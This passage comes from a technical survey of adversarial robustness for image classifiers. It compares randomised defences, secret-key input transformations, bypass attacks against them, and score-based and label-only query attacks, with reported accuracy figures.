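A pixel whose colour is close to a centre gets the same replacement whether or not an attacker has nudged it. If the colour is halfway between two centres, the pixel is assigned to one of them roughly at random, so a nudge changes the odds only slightly.

This reasoning leads to a guarantee. Let the margin be the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the transformed clean image and the transformed altered image, a measure of how easily anyone could tell the two distributions apart. Zhang and Liang prove that

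margin after attack ≥ margin before attack − √(2D)

If D is less than half the square of the original margin, the correct answer remains the most likely. The classifier can then find it by majority vote over many draws, regardless of what the attacker knows.

The difficulty is the size of D. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on n pixels with three colour channels, the bound is D ≤ 3nε²/(2σ²), where ε is the maximum change to each colour value. For a 299 × 299 image with σ = 32 and a change of one shade out of 255, the bound is 131. The guarantee holds only if the bound is below 0.5, even when the margin is perfect. Discretisation reduced the bound to about a third of its size, and the ImageNet guarantees were useful only for changes below a tenth of a shade.

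Measured accuracy was much higher. Zhang and Liang used 1,000 ImageNet images and ten steps of PGD, averaging 100 gradients at each step.

| Defence | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30.7% | 9.8% | 2.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Randomised discretisation | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

The gain over noise alone shows that discretisation helped, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 97.1% to 88.6%. Ten steps is a short attack by later standards, so a longer attack may reduce accuracy well below the figure in the last row.

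### Malware detection and feature squeezing

Podschwadt and Takabi included random feature nullification in their comparison of malware defences. They used 398 Android apps, half of them malicious, each described by 330 permission-based features. The table shows the share of test malware that each detector missed.

| Attack | No defence | Nullification | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 85.6% | 2.7% |
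| JSMA, adding features | 100% | 100% | 27.5% |
| FGSM with rounding, repeated | 100% | 13.7% | 7.8% |
| MalGAN | 77.1% | 100% | 62.5% |

The first row shows that, with nullification, malware was far more likely to get past the detector if nobody altered it, so the 13.7% is not evidence that the defence succeeded. Podschwadt and Takabi note that the results varied a lot, as one would expect from a random network, and the test set had only about 50 malicious apps. Wang and colleagues had 10,000 features, many of them probably redundant, so their network could lose most of them and still recognise malware. A detector that relies on permissions has fewer features it can lose.

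Sharad, Truong and colleagues separated the effects of different kinds of attacker knowledge in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018). Their black-box attacker has only public information, their grey-box attacker knows the network but not the defence, and their white-box attacker knows both. They added uniform random noise to each pixel before feature squeezing and measured average accuracy over 200 runs against a set of grey-box attacks.

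| Squeezer | Altered images, without noise | Altered images, with noise | Clean images, without noise | Clean images, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1-bit rounding | 62.7% | 61.0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 5-bit rounding | 20.6% | 49.2% | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median | 77.3% | 78.4% | 89.3% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet, 4-bit rounding | 52.1% | 67.9% | 68.0% | 61.0% |
| ImageNet, 2 × 2 median | 68.1% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 57.0% |

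Noise helped mainly where the squeezer was weak. On ImageNet, noise without any squeezer reached 67.8% accuracy on altered images and 64% on clean ones, so the rounding added nothing. The protection should also extend to black-box attackers, who know less than these attackers did.

Sharad and colleagues ran white-box attacks using EOT, BPDA or both against three randomised defences on 100 ImageNet images, and all three defences failed. However, the attacks needed more iterations and larger changes to the image than they did without randomness. Without it, fewer than 20 iterations gave the attacker's chosen class a probability of 0.8. Against randomised squeezing, reaching a probability of 0.6 took 45 iterations at the lower noise level and 140 at the higher one. The change needed to the image, measured as a normalised distance, rose from under 0.02 to over 0.035.

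Sharad and colleagues think this could be enough for applications where the attacker has little time or can make only tiny changes. Athalye and colleagues reject the argument about time, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust. The larger distortion that attacks need is better evidence of robustness, because it can exceed the attacker's distortion limit, but the noise that makes it necessary also makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images.

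### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that combines copies of an image at several resolutions, with added noise and random shifts in position, contrast and colour. It also attaches a small classifier to each of several layers of one network and combines their scores using a rule called CrossMax. This rule rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the third-highest score for each class. They claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training.

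When an attack with no limit on perturbation size pushed a blank image towards "cat", the result looked somewhat like a cat. Robust models often behave this way, so this seemed to be especially persuasive evidence that the gradients were informative.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested the released code. The 72% came from larger models that were trained for longer and were not public. They first plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes, which became much smoother when they fixed the random choices. They also rebuilt the network's final layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time, which showed that the attack was too weak.

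They then strengthened the attack in stages, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 test images.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| The same, crafted on a copy that averages the votes instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% |
| The same, with more draws, further steps and a different loss | 11.3% |
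| Best of this and a second adaptive attack, for each image | 10.9% |

Randomness accounted for only part of the apparent robustness, since bypassing CrossMax caused the largest single drop in accuracy. In a separate test that varied the number of random draws, accuracy kept falling until the attack averaged about 100 draws per step.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that the first version of the attack exceeded its budget by up to 20 times, because each stage measured its change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Fort found that the defence kept some robustness when the attack stayed within its budget. The figures in the table come from the corrected version, which saves the altered images and checks them with a separate program.

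The number of draws is also the main weakness in the evidence for a newer result. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a randomised network under 100 steps of PGD with the same budget. That would be slightly higher than the 75.28% of the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison, although the attacks differ. The PGD test restarted five times but averaged only five draws per step. The evaluation is more thorough than most because it also includes a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, an attack that uses only the model's outputs, and transfer attacks. However, an attack with 100 draws would be a fairer test of the 76.1% figure.

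### When mixing classifiers helps

Although these particular defences failed, game theory gives a general reason why randomness could help. Suppose a spammer can make only one change to a message, and the defender has two filters. Deleting "prize" gets the message past filter A but not filter B, and adding "meeting" gets it past B but not A. If the defender always uses the same filter, a spammer who knows which one can always evade it. If the defender tosses a coin to choose the filter for each message, half the spam is caught on average, whichever change the spammer makes.

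Dhillon and colleagues motivate pruning by treating defence as a game in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. In such games the best strategy is generally a random one. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves a more specific result about a mixture that uses one classifier most of the time and occasionally a second, trained to do well against the best attack on the first. For suitable proportions, the mixture has a strictly lower expected error under attack than the first classifier alone, even when the attacker responds optimally to the mixture. The theorem assumes that the attacker is penalised more for larger perturbations, and the improvement may be small.

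Randomisation gives no benefit if the attacker can evade every classifier in the mixture with the same modified input. For example, a spammer who can make two edits can delete "prize" and add "meeting" to pass both filters every time. Image models often have this weakness, because a perturbation crafted on one network tends to work on similar ones, and the random versions of a single network are very similar.

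This may explain why Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that most defences that randomly transform the input had too little randomness to withstand even ordinary PGD, without EOT. Training can make the problem worse. Dhillon and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout gained no robustness from using it at prediction time, and suspected that training had taught the network to behave similarly under every dropout mask. A designer wants the network to classify clean images correctly whatever the random draw, but the less the draw affects the network, the less it can disrupt an attack. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* concludes that randomness rarely helps unless the defence has a principled reason to include it.

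Randomised smoothing has such a reason. It adds Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the most common answer. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) gives the definition as

F(x) = the class c that maximises Pr( f(x + η) = c )

A theorem by Cohen and colleagues (2019) guarantees that this answer stays the same for any change up to a straight-line distance of

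R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes under noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. More noise widens the radius only if the classifier can still recognise the image. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) points to the same limit in theory: beyond linear classifiers, enough noise to remove small pockets of misclassified inputs also introduces a lot of error.

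The guarantee concerns the most likely answer over all possible noise, which is a fixed property of the input, so it does not depend on surprising the attacker. *Stochastic Security* (2020) similarly argues that if a defence averages its outputs over random transformations, the true average is a deterministic classifier, and an attack counts as successful only if it changes that average, not just the output for one random draw.

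### Attackers who try again

A defender who does not average predictions is vulnerable to repeated attempts. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same input N times and needs only one error. If the classifier is right with probability p on each independent try, it is right every time with probability pᴺ. At p = 0.99, an attacker who tries 100 times succeeds with probability 63%. If the defender instead drew the noise once and reused it, resubmitting an input would always give the same result, so about 99% of such inputs would stay correctly classified however often the attacker sent them.

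This attacker needs no gradients and sees only the classifier's decision. The threat is serious where attempts take little effort and carry little risk, but much smaller where one detected attempt gets an account blocked.

An attacker who relies on queries can also detect the randomness. Sethi and colleagues simulated an attacker who submitted each probe several times and treated any probe that got inconsistent answers as malicious. This filtering raised the attack rate by 16.7%. Some defenders still add noise specifically to mislead query attacks, as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes.

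Lucas and colleagues then tested whether randomness was the source of the robustness. They made deterministic versions of three defences by resetting the random seed before every prediction, then attacked the random and deterministic versions with PGD on CIFAR-10. For randomised smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once the classifier combined about five noisy copies of the image, far fewer than the 100 it normally uses. Another defence adds noise and then refines the image with an energy-based model, which scores how natural an image looks. It was also about as robust with fixed noise as with random noise.

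DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, was the exception, scoring 88% with fresh noise and 67% with fixed noise. Lucas and colleagues stress that most of the robustness remained with fixed noise. But alternating between two noise patterns raised the score to 83%, and cycling through three raised it to 88%. An attacker who knows all three patterns should be able to average over them with little difficulty, so much of the 21-point gap probably arose because the attack handled changing noise badly.

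They advise designers to avoid randomness in white-box defences where they can, since a deterministic model is easier to test and an attacker gains nothing by retrying the same input. An attacker who knows the seed can predict fixed noise, so its randomness offers no protection. If the seed is kept secret, the method becomes a key-based defence. Designers can also confine the randomness to training. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) does this by running graphics processors at reduced voltage while the network learns, so that hardware faults act as noise. The trained network's predictions remain deterministic.

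## Transforming features with a secret key

A defender can transform every training image with a secret key, train the classifier on the results, and transform each new input with the same key. The key is chosen at random once and then kept fixed, because an attacker can average over randomness that is redrawn for every input. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, everything except the key can be public, including the design of the transformation and the classifier's weights.

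### Shuffling the whole image

Taran and colleagues argue that most defences fail because the attacker knows as much as the defender, or can easily find out. A secret key gives the defender an advantage. They want the key to be random and different for every classifier, so each self-driving car, for example, would have its own. They would also prefer a transformation with no usable gradient.

Taran and colleagues tested the simplest transformation they could think of, a secret permutation of all 784 pixels. On MNIST, three versions of Carlini and Wagner's attack raised an ordinary network's error rate from 1% to about 100%. The network trained on permuted images had an error rate of 3% without an attack and 9% to 15% with one. Results were similar on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. But they apparently computed the attacks on the ordinary network, so the figures measure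 how well those adversarial examples transfer to a permuted network, not what an attacker who plans for the permutation could do.

Permuting a whole image also separates neighbouring pixels, which image networks depend on to recognise edges and textures. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) applied the method to harder images and reported clean accuracy of 65% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet.

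### Shuffling within blocks

AprilPyone and Kiya keep the overall layout of the image and shuffle only within small blocks:

1. Divide the image into blocks of 4 × 4 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each block is a row of 48 numbers.
2. Use the key to generate a random permutation v of the positions 1 to 48.
3. In every block, move the number at position k to position vₖ. All blocks use the same permutation.
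4. Put the blocks back in their original places and pass the image to the classifier, which has trained on images shuffled with the same key.

With a block of only four numbers, (10, 20, 30, 40), and v = (3, 1, 4, 2), the first number moves to position 3, the second to position 1, and so on. The result is (20, 40, 10, 30).

A block of 48 numbers has 48! (about 2²⁰³) permutations, which is too many to try them all. The shuffled CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 91.8%, compared with 95.5% for an ordinary network.

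AprilPyone and Kiya tested two other transformations. Bit flipping inverts half of the 48 values, chosen by the key, so that a value of 10 out of 255 becomes 245. The other method encrypts half of the values with a cipher. Both have about 2⁴⁵ possible keys for a 4 × 4 block.

The attackers knew the method and the weights but not the key. Some ran PGD with a key of their own. Others searched for a better key by starting from a random one, swapping two entries at a time, and keeping each swap that raised the classifier's accuracy on 128 images. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on CIFAR-10.

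| Attack | Pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | Encrypted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with a key of the attacker's own | 3.3% | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Best of many random keys | 4.5% | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| Key improved by swapping | 3.7% | 77.8% | 3.3% |
| Gradient averaged over 30 keys | 1.7% | 1.6% | 5.2% |
| Substitute trained with another key | 5.1% | 1.5% | 6.4% |

The swapping attack on bit flipping should have been a warning, because it succeeded in ten rounds with at most 11,280 swaps, a tiny fraction of 2⁴⁵. It worked because a partly correct key gives partly correct classifications, so the attacker can tell whether a swap was an improvement, which a good cipher would prevent.

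Larger blocks made bit flipping an even weaker defense. A 16 × 16 block has about 2⁷⁶³ possible keys, yet PGD with a wrong key succeeded on 99% of images. The network may have learned features that barely depended on the key.

Pixel shuffling survived all these attacks, and AprilPyone and Kiya reported that their defences outperformed adversarial training. But every attack in the table involved either guessing a key or training a new model with a guessed key, so the table includes no attacks that avoid using a key.

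### LINAC

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) designed a more complicated transformation, LINAC, and spent most of their paper, *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, attacking it. LINAC relies on a small neural network that stores a single image. Given a pixel's coordinates, the network outputs that pixel's colour.

1. The key, a 64-bit number, seeds a random number generator. The generator sets the starting weights of a network with five hidden layers of 256 units each.
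2. This network trains on the one image to be classified, 32 pixels at a time, in an order that also comes from the key. It stops after ten passes over the image, before it can reproduce the colours exactly.
3. For each pixel, LINAC feeds the coordinates into the trained network and records the 256 outputs of the middle hidden layer.
4. The classifier receives these 256 numbers for each pixel instead of the three colour values.

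Every image starts from the same weights and uses the same pixel order, so the transformation is deterministic. It roughly doubles the computation needed for each prediction. The defended CIFAR-10 classifier had a clean accuracy of 93.1%.

The attacker knows the algorithm, the training data and the classifier's weights, but does not know the key and cannot query the deployed system. These two limits rule out ordinary BPDA, which has to run the real transformation in the forward pass.

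Rusu and colleagues first tried to guess the key by drawing 100,000 keys at random and measuring the classifier's accuracy on 100 images transformed with each. Accuracy averaged about 30% and reached 57% at best, so none was close to an adequate substitute for the real key. They then trained ten LINAC classifiers with the ten best guesses and used them as surrogates. Even with all ten surrogates combined, the target's robust accuracy was 75.6%.

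Attacks that changed LINAC itself worked better. If the small network outputs its final layer instead of its middle one, the result is an approximate copy of the image, so BPDA can treat the whole transformation as the identity. An attack using ten such surrogates reduced accuracy to 51.2%.

### The bypass attack

Rusu and colleagues then stopped trying to imitate the secret step. Their *parametric bypass approximation* replaces it with anything that makes the known classifier work:

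1. Take the defended classifier's published weights w and freeze them.
2. In place of the secret transformation, put a small trainable layer h with parameters ψ, which takes ordinary images as input.
3. Train only ψ, on ordinary labelled images, until the frozen classifier gives the right answers:

   ψ\* = arg min over ψ of E[ J(w, h(x; ψ), y) ]

4. Run PGD on the combined model, using h in both the forward and the backward pass.
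5. Submit the resulting image to the real system, which applies its secret transformation as usual.

The toy spam filter shows why the attacker can succeed without the key. Suppose its five weights are public, but a secret permutation P determines which word each weight applies to. The score is w · (Px), and its gradient with respect to the words is Pᵀw. The attacker trains a matrix H so that w · (Hx) gives the right labels. "Prize" appears mostly in spam and "meeting" mostly in legitimate mail, so training gives "prize" a positive effect on the score and "meeting" a negative one. The attack only needs Hᵀw to point in roughly the same direction as Pᵀw, even though H may look nothing like P. Matching only the five signs gives an alignment of 0.97.

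For such a simple filter, the attacker could just as well train a new one. With a deep network, the frozen weights are valuable because they contain most of the target's own decision rule. If h is a matrix H, the gradient is

∇ₓ J(w, Hx, y) = Hᵀ ∇_z J(w, z, y), evaluated at z = Hx

The first factor is an estimate, but the second comes from the target's real layers. Athalye and colleagues had found that approximating a transformation in both the forward and backward passes usually makes an attack fail. However, their approximation was generic, whereas the bypass layer was trained together with the frozen classifier.

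Rusu and colleagues attacked pixel shuffling with a single linear layer. A permutation is linear, so a linear layer applied to each block can undo it exactly. For a block of 48 values, the layer needs 48 × 48 = 2,304 weights. They attacked LINAC with one 3 × 3 convolution, which computes 256 features from each pixel and its immediate neighbours.

The table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10 when they can change each pixel by at most 8/255. An image counts as correctly classified only if it withstood all four attack methods that Rusu and colleagues ran, including AutoAttack and a gradient-free search.

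| Model on which the attacker crafts the examples | Pixel shuffling | LINAC |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 96.98% | 93.08% |
| Undefended network | 60.65% | 81.91% |
| Network adversarially trained against per-pixel changes | 30.61% | 54.97% |
| Network adversarially trained against straight-line changes | 21.17% | 39.20% |
| Ten LINAC networks with guessed keys | – | 75.64% |
| Ten networks using LINAC's approximate image | – | 51.17% |
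| All 23 of the models above | – | 37.04% |
| Bypass classifier | 0.00% | 35.32% |

Pixel shuffling gave no protection once the attacker used the bypass. Even ordinary transfer attacks, which ignored the defence, did much better than AprilPyone and Kiya's tests had suggested.

LINAC's bypass classifier scored 95.35% on clean images, higher than the real system, probably because the convolution discards less detail than LINAC does. PGD reduced the bypass classifier's accuracy to 0%, but many of the adversarial examples it found failed against the real system. This may be because the bypass's decision boundaries, when plotted, were much smoother than LINAC's, so an example that crossed one did not always cross the other. A larger bypass layer might follow the real boundaries more closely.

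The 35.32% is therefore a loose upper limit, because it comes from the bypass alone and an attacker could also try the 23 other models on each image. Rusu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that LINAC is robust. When they instead limited the straight-line distance of the change to 0.5, accuracy after the bypass attack was 61.2%.

Two comparisons make the result less impressive. An attacker who knows nothing about LINAC already reduces its accuracy to 39.2% by using the most useful adversarially trained network available for download. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has similar clean accuracy and keeps 75.28% accuracy under the same budget, even though its attacker knows everything about it.

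### Why a large key space did not help

The size of the key space matters only to an attacker who has to find the key. The bypass attacker instead adjusts a few thousand weights together, and each training step makes the frozen classifier slightly more accurate. The training takes 300 passes over the training images for pixel shuffling and 100 for LINAC, whether the key space contains 2⁶⁴ keys or 2²⁰³.

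Taran and colleagues assumed that hiding the output of the secret step would stop an attacker from training a substitute for it. Rusu and colleagues' attacker trains one without seeing that output, using the labels of ordinary images and the classifier's weights.

A secret permutation meets Taran and colleagues' requirement that the transformation be independent of the training data. But the classifier is trained on images transformed with that particular key, so its weights depend on both the images and the key. Publishing the weights therefore gives evidence of the kind of input the classifier was trained on.

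A stronger cipher is not an obvious solution, because proper encryption would remove every pattern that an attacker could use, and the classifier has to learn from those patterns too. Shuffling the whole image hides more than shuffling small blocks, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 30 points. Theoretical work on computational hardness suggests that some classifiers could avoid this tradeoff, but Rusu and colleagues note that nobody knows how to build one for real images.

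Much of LINAC's resistance also comes from discarding detail. When the small network made 100 passes over each image and its final layer was used as the output, it reproduced the image accurately. Clean accuracy rose to 96.9%, but the robustness disappeared, even though the transformation still used a key.

### Hiding part of the network as well

Later designs address the bypass attack in different ways, and some don't address it. MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings*, cite the attack and keep more of the model secret. (MaungMaung is the AprilPyone of the shuffling paper.) They start from a public ImageNet network and, for each of five keys, retrain only the first layer, which turns each block of pixels into features, and the last, which chooses the class. They then pick one key at random for each prediction. The keys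 and retrained layers are secret, but the rest of the network is public.

The attacker cannot run the bypass attack as Rusu and colleagues described it, because there is no longer a complete classifier to freeze. But the original public network is already a kind of bypass, since it connects ordinary images to the same middle layers. Adversarial examples made on it reduced accuracy from 71.6% on clean images to 64.7%. Examples made on substitutes trained with guessed keys were less effective, reducing accuracy only to 70.1%. When the attacker averaged gradients over five such substitutes, up to 14.8% of attacks succeeded.

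The results are good for the defender, but much of the protection now comes from hidden weights rather than a hidden key. Clean accuracy also fell by almost nine points from the public network's 80.2%. MaungMaung and colleagues say the method needs further testing against adaptive attacks. For instance, an attacker could train new first and last layers to imitate the deployed system's answers.

In *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023) have a more modest goal. They give each phone or car a classifier with its own key, so that someone who takes one device apart cannot reuse the resulting adversarial examples on the others. They adapt a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of blocks, either by retraining all its weights or by using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights.

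| Classifier (16 × 16 blocks) | Clean accuracy | Attack through the public network | Attack through a substitute with a guessed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights retrained | 82.0% | 78.7% | 79.6% |
| LoRA | 79.7% | 79.0% | 0.7% |

With changes of at most 4/255 per pixel, an attack on one LoRA classifier also fooled another on nearly every image, although their keys differed. LoRA trained only 1.4 million weights, compared with 86.6 million for full retraining, and MaungMaung and colleagues suspect that it did not let the first layer adapt fully to the shuffling. Different keys evidently do not guarantee different classifiers, so a manufacturer would have to test how well attacks transfer between its devices. The study does not include a bypass attack.

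### Ensembles with several keys

Another weakness is that an attacker who can query the system may not need its key or its weights. To address this, *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024) trains four vision transformers with four shuffling keys. For each prediction, the system shuffles the image with every key, runs all four networks, picks three or four of the outputs at random and averages them.

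The next table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy with a budget of 8/255. Auto-PGD is a gradient-based version of PGD that sets its step size automatically. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and uses only the system's responses to determine which changes help the attack and should be kept.

| System | Clean | Auto-PGD, without the keys | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
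| One transformer with a key | 97.7% | 93.8% | 0.4% |
| Four with keys, fixed average | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Four with keys, random selection | 98.2% | 98.2% | 76.5% |

The key did not stop Square Attack, because the system itself applies the right key to every query. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 1.5%, while the gradient-based Auto-PGD left it at 98.2%. Auto-PGD clearly failed to find adversarial examples that exist, so the high accuracy in its column should worry a defender more than reassure one.

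Random selection accounts for nearly all the improvement against Square Attack, but an attacker may be able to remove its effect. There are only five ways to choose three or four of the four outputs, so someone who sends each query many times and averages the answers gets approximately the fixed average, which Square Attack reduced to 1.5% accuracy. Iijima and colleagues do not report this test. They compare their system favourably with the leading models on RobustBench, but those models are tested against attackers who know everything about them.

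They did measure what happens when keys leak, using Auto-PGD against the random ensemble:

| Keys leaked, out of four | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% |
| 1 | 95.7% |
| 2 | 27.9% |
| 4 | 0.3% |

One leaked key does little damage because the other networks outvote the one the attacker can fool, but two leaked keys are usually enough to break the system. Spreading the secret over several keys therefore helps against a single leak, but it helps less if all the keys are stored together.

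Iijima and colleagues do not report a bypass attack either, and their design looks especially exposed to one. A vision transformer begins by multiplying each block of pixels, x, by a matrix M. In this system the blocks that the key shuffles are exactly the blocks that the transformer reads, so the first step computes

M(Px) = (MP)x

An ordinary transformer whose first matrix is MP would give the same output for the unshuffled image. An attacker with the weights therefore has to learn only one matrix per network, which a linear bypass layer can represent exactly. If the training succeeds for all four networks, the attacker is in much the same position as one who has all four keys. Until someone tries this attack, the 98.2% without leaked keys is weak evidence about an attacker who has the weights.

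### A detector with secret rounding

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) uses a key to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. The detector multiplies each pixel value by 10ᵏ and rounds it to a neighbouring prime number. A secret bit for each pixel determines whether to round down or up. With k = 2, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41.

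The detector then looks up the image's nearest neighbours twice, once using the features of an ordinary image network and once using the rounded pixels. An adversarial perturbation changes the network's features a lot but the rounded pixels only slightly, so the two sets of neighbours should differ. The detector computes six numbers that compare the distances and class labels in the two sets, and an SVM uses them to decide whether the image is adversarial.

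It correctly classified more than 95% of inputs as clean or adversarial for 12 of 13 attacks on CIFAR-10, and 85.7% for the other attack, blurring. Its accuracy was still 84% to 90% on three sets of images against attackers who knew the design but not the bits and tried to make the two neighbourhoods agree.

There are 2³⁰⁷² possible bit vectors for a CIFAR-10 image, but the key has very little effect. With k = 4, a setting Kaul and colleagues discuss, neighbouring primes below 10,000 are never more than 36 apart, so the secret bit can change a pixel by at most 0.0036, which is less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. An attacker who ignores the bits and leaves the pixels unrounded already has a close copy of the secret image, without training a bypass. At this setting, the detector's strength probably comes from comparing neighbourhoods, not from the key. Testing the detector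 with the bits revealed would settle this, but the main results include no such test.

The proof does not close this gap. Kaul and colleagues show that the disagreement D² for an adversarial input, measured with a distance suited to comparing two different spaces, satisfies

D² ≥ 2θ(1 − θ)(γ − d)², if γ > d

The input's neighbours in the network's feature space form a near group and a far group. The gap between the groups is γ, and the far group's share of the neighbours is θ. The neighbourhood has width d in the rounded pixels. If an attacker keeps γ no larger than d, the guarantee is empty, and nothing in the formula prevents this.

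### Storing and replacing the key

According to AprilPyone and Kiya, the provider can store the key, as in a self-driving car, or the user can supply it with each request to an online service. If users supply it, every legitimate user has the key, so it can protect only against outsiders. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020), which introduced block shuffling, recommends keeping the key on the provider's server.

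A car or phone is harder to protect because the attacker may own it. A key is small enough to store in secure hardware, but the device has to apply it to every image. If an attacker can read the shuffled image on its way to the classifier, they can recover the whole permutation from one picture by filling a block with 48 different values and seeing where each one ends up. With LINAC, the attacker could collect pairs of original and transformed images and train a substitute on them. The protected hardware therefore has to run at least the first layers of the classifier as well.

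Some other keyed defences avoid this problem. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026), which deals with attackers who tamper with a model's weights, confines its preparation step to a trusted execution environment and then assumes that the attacker can read all the final parameters. A secret that transforms inputs, however, is still needed after preparation.

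If the weights leak but the key does not, block shuffling no longer protects the classifier, as the bypass attack showed, while LINAC still gives some protection. If the weights stay secret too, an attacker can still use transfer attacks or query the system. The key is useful mainly against someone who has the weights but cannot see the transformed images or send many queries. A thief who copies a model file from a backup could fit this description, but the owner of a device that runs the classifier is unlikely to.

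Replacing a leaked key is not easy either, because a new key requires a new classifier. In MaungMaung and colleagues' study of giving each device its own key, retraining all the weights for one key took about 15 hours on four data-centre graphics processors. Using LoRA instead took about 20 hours on one processor, but adversarial examples transferred between the classifiers it produced.

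## Keeping the parameters behind a query interface

The most common way to hide a model's parameters is to run the model on the owner's server, where users can only send inputs and receive outputs. Attackers can then no longer backpropagate through the model, but they can still learn something about it from every output. How much they learn depends mainly on whether the service returns a score for each class or only the top label.

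### Attacks that use scores

An attacker who sees scores can track the gap between the correct class y and its strongest rival:

L(x) = f_y(x) − max f_k(x), over all classes k other than y

The attack succeeds once L drops below zero. To find out which way to push the input, the attacker can measure the slope by finite differences. Raising a single pixel value i by a small amount η gives

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ ( L(x + η eᵢ) − L(x) ) / η

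where eᵢ is 1 at position i and 0 elsewhere. For an input with d values, a full gradient takes d + 1 queries. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so one step of PGD would cost 3,073 queries. A 224 × 224 colour photograph would need 150,529.

It is cheaper to nudge all the pixels at once in m random directions uᵢ and average the results:

ĝ = (1/m) Σᵢ [ ( L(x + η uᵢ) − L(x) ) / η ] uᵢ

Estimating the gradient from m random directions takes m + 1 queries per step, and the estimate is rough. With 50 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, its alignment with the true gradient is typically √(50/3,123), or 0.13, which is seven times the alignment of a single random guess.

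Random search does without a gradient altogether. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, described a version that remains a standard test:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which shifts every colour channel up or down by the full budget ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position and set the shift of each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε.
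3. Send the new image to the service. Keep the change if L has fallen, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the label changes or the queries run out.

Each step uses one query. On a 224 × 224 photograph, the first squares are about 50 pixels wide. Squares suit image networks because their filters process small patches of neighbouring pixels. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels at random, the average attack on an ImageNet network took 339 queries, compared with 73 for squares. On another network, the stripes alone were enough to cause misclassification for at least half the images.

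### Attacks that use only labels

A service that returns only a label gives no sign of progress until the label changes. An attacker can still measure how far away the decision boundary is in a given direction v:

g(v) = the smallest r for which the label of x + r v/‖v‖ is no longer y

Binary search finds this distance. Ten queries narrow a range from 0 to 1 down to about 0.001. The attacker can check whether a new direction is better than the best one so far with a single query at the best distance found. If the label stays the same there, the attacker drops the new direction. Many recent attacks use directions that move every pixel fully up or fully down, and try flipping blocks of pixels from one to the other.

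*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved this search by choosing a better starting direction and better blocks. Its attack fooled an ImageNet network on 66% of images within 100 queries and 97.5% within 1,000. The table compares it with older label-only attacks and with score-based attacks that Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) ran on the same type of network in *Random Logit Scaling*. Every attack could change each pixel by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

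| Attack | Sees | Query limit | Success | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (random directions) | Scores | 10,000 | 99.3% | 1,406 |
| Square Attack | Scores | 10,000 | 100% | 74 |
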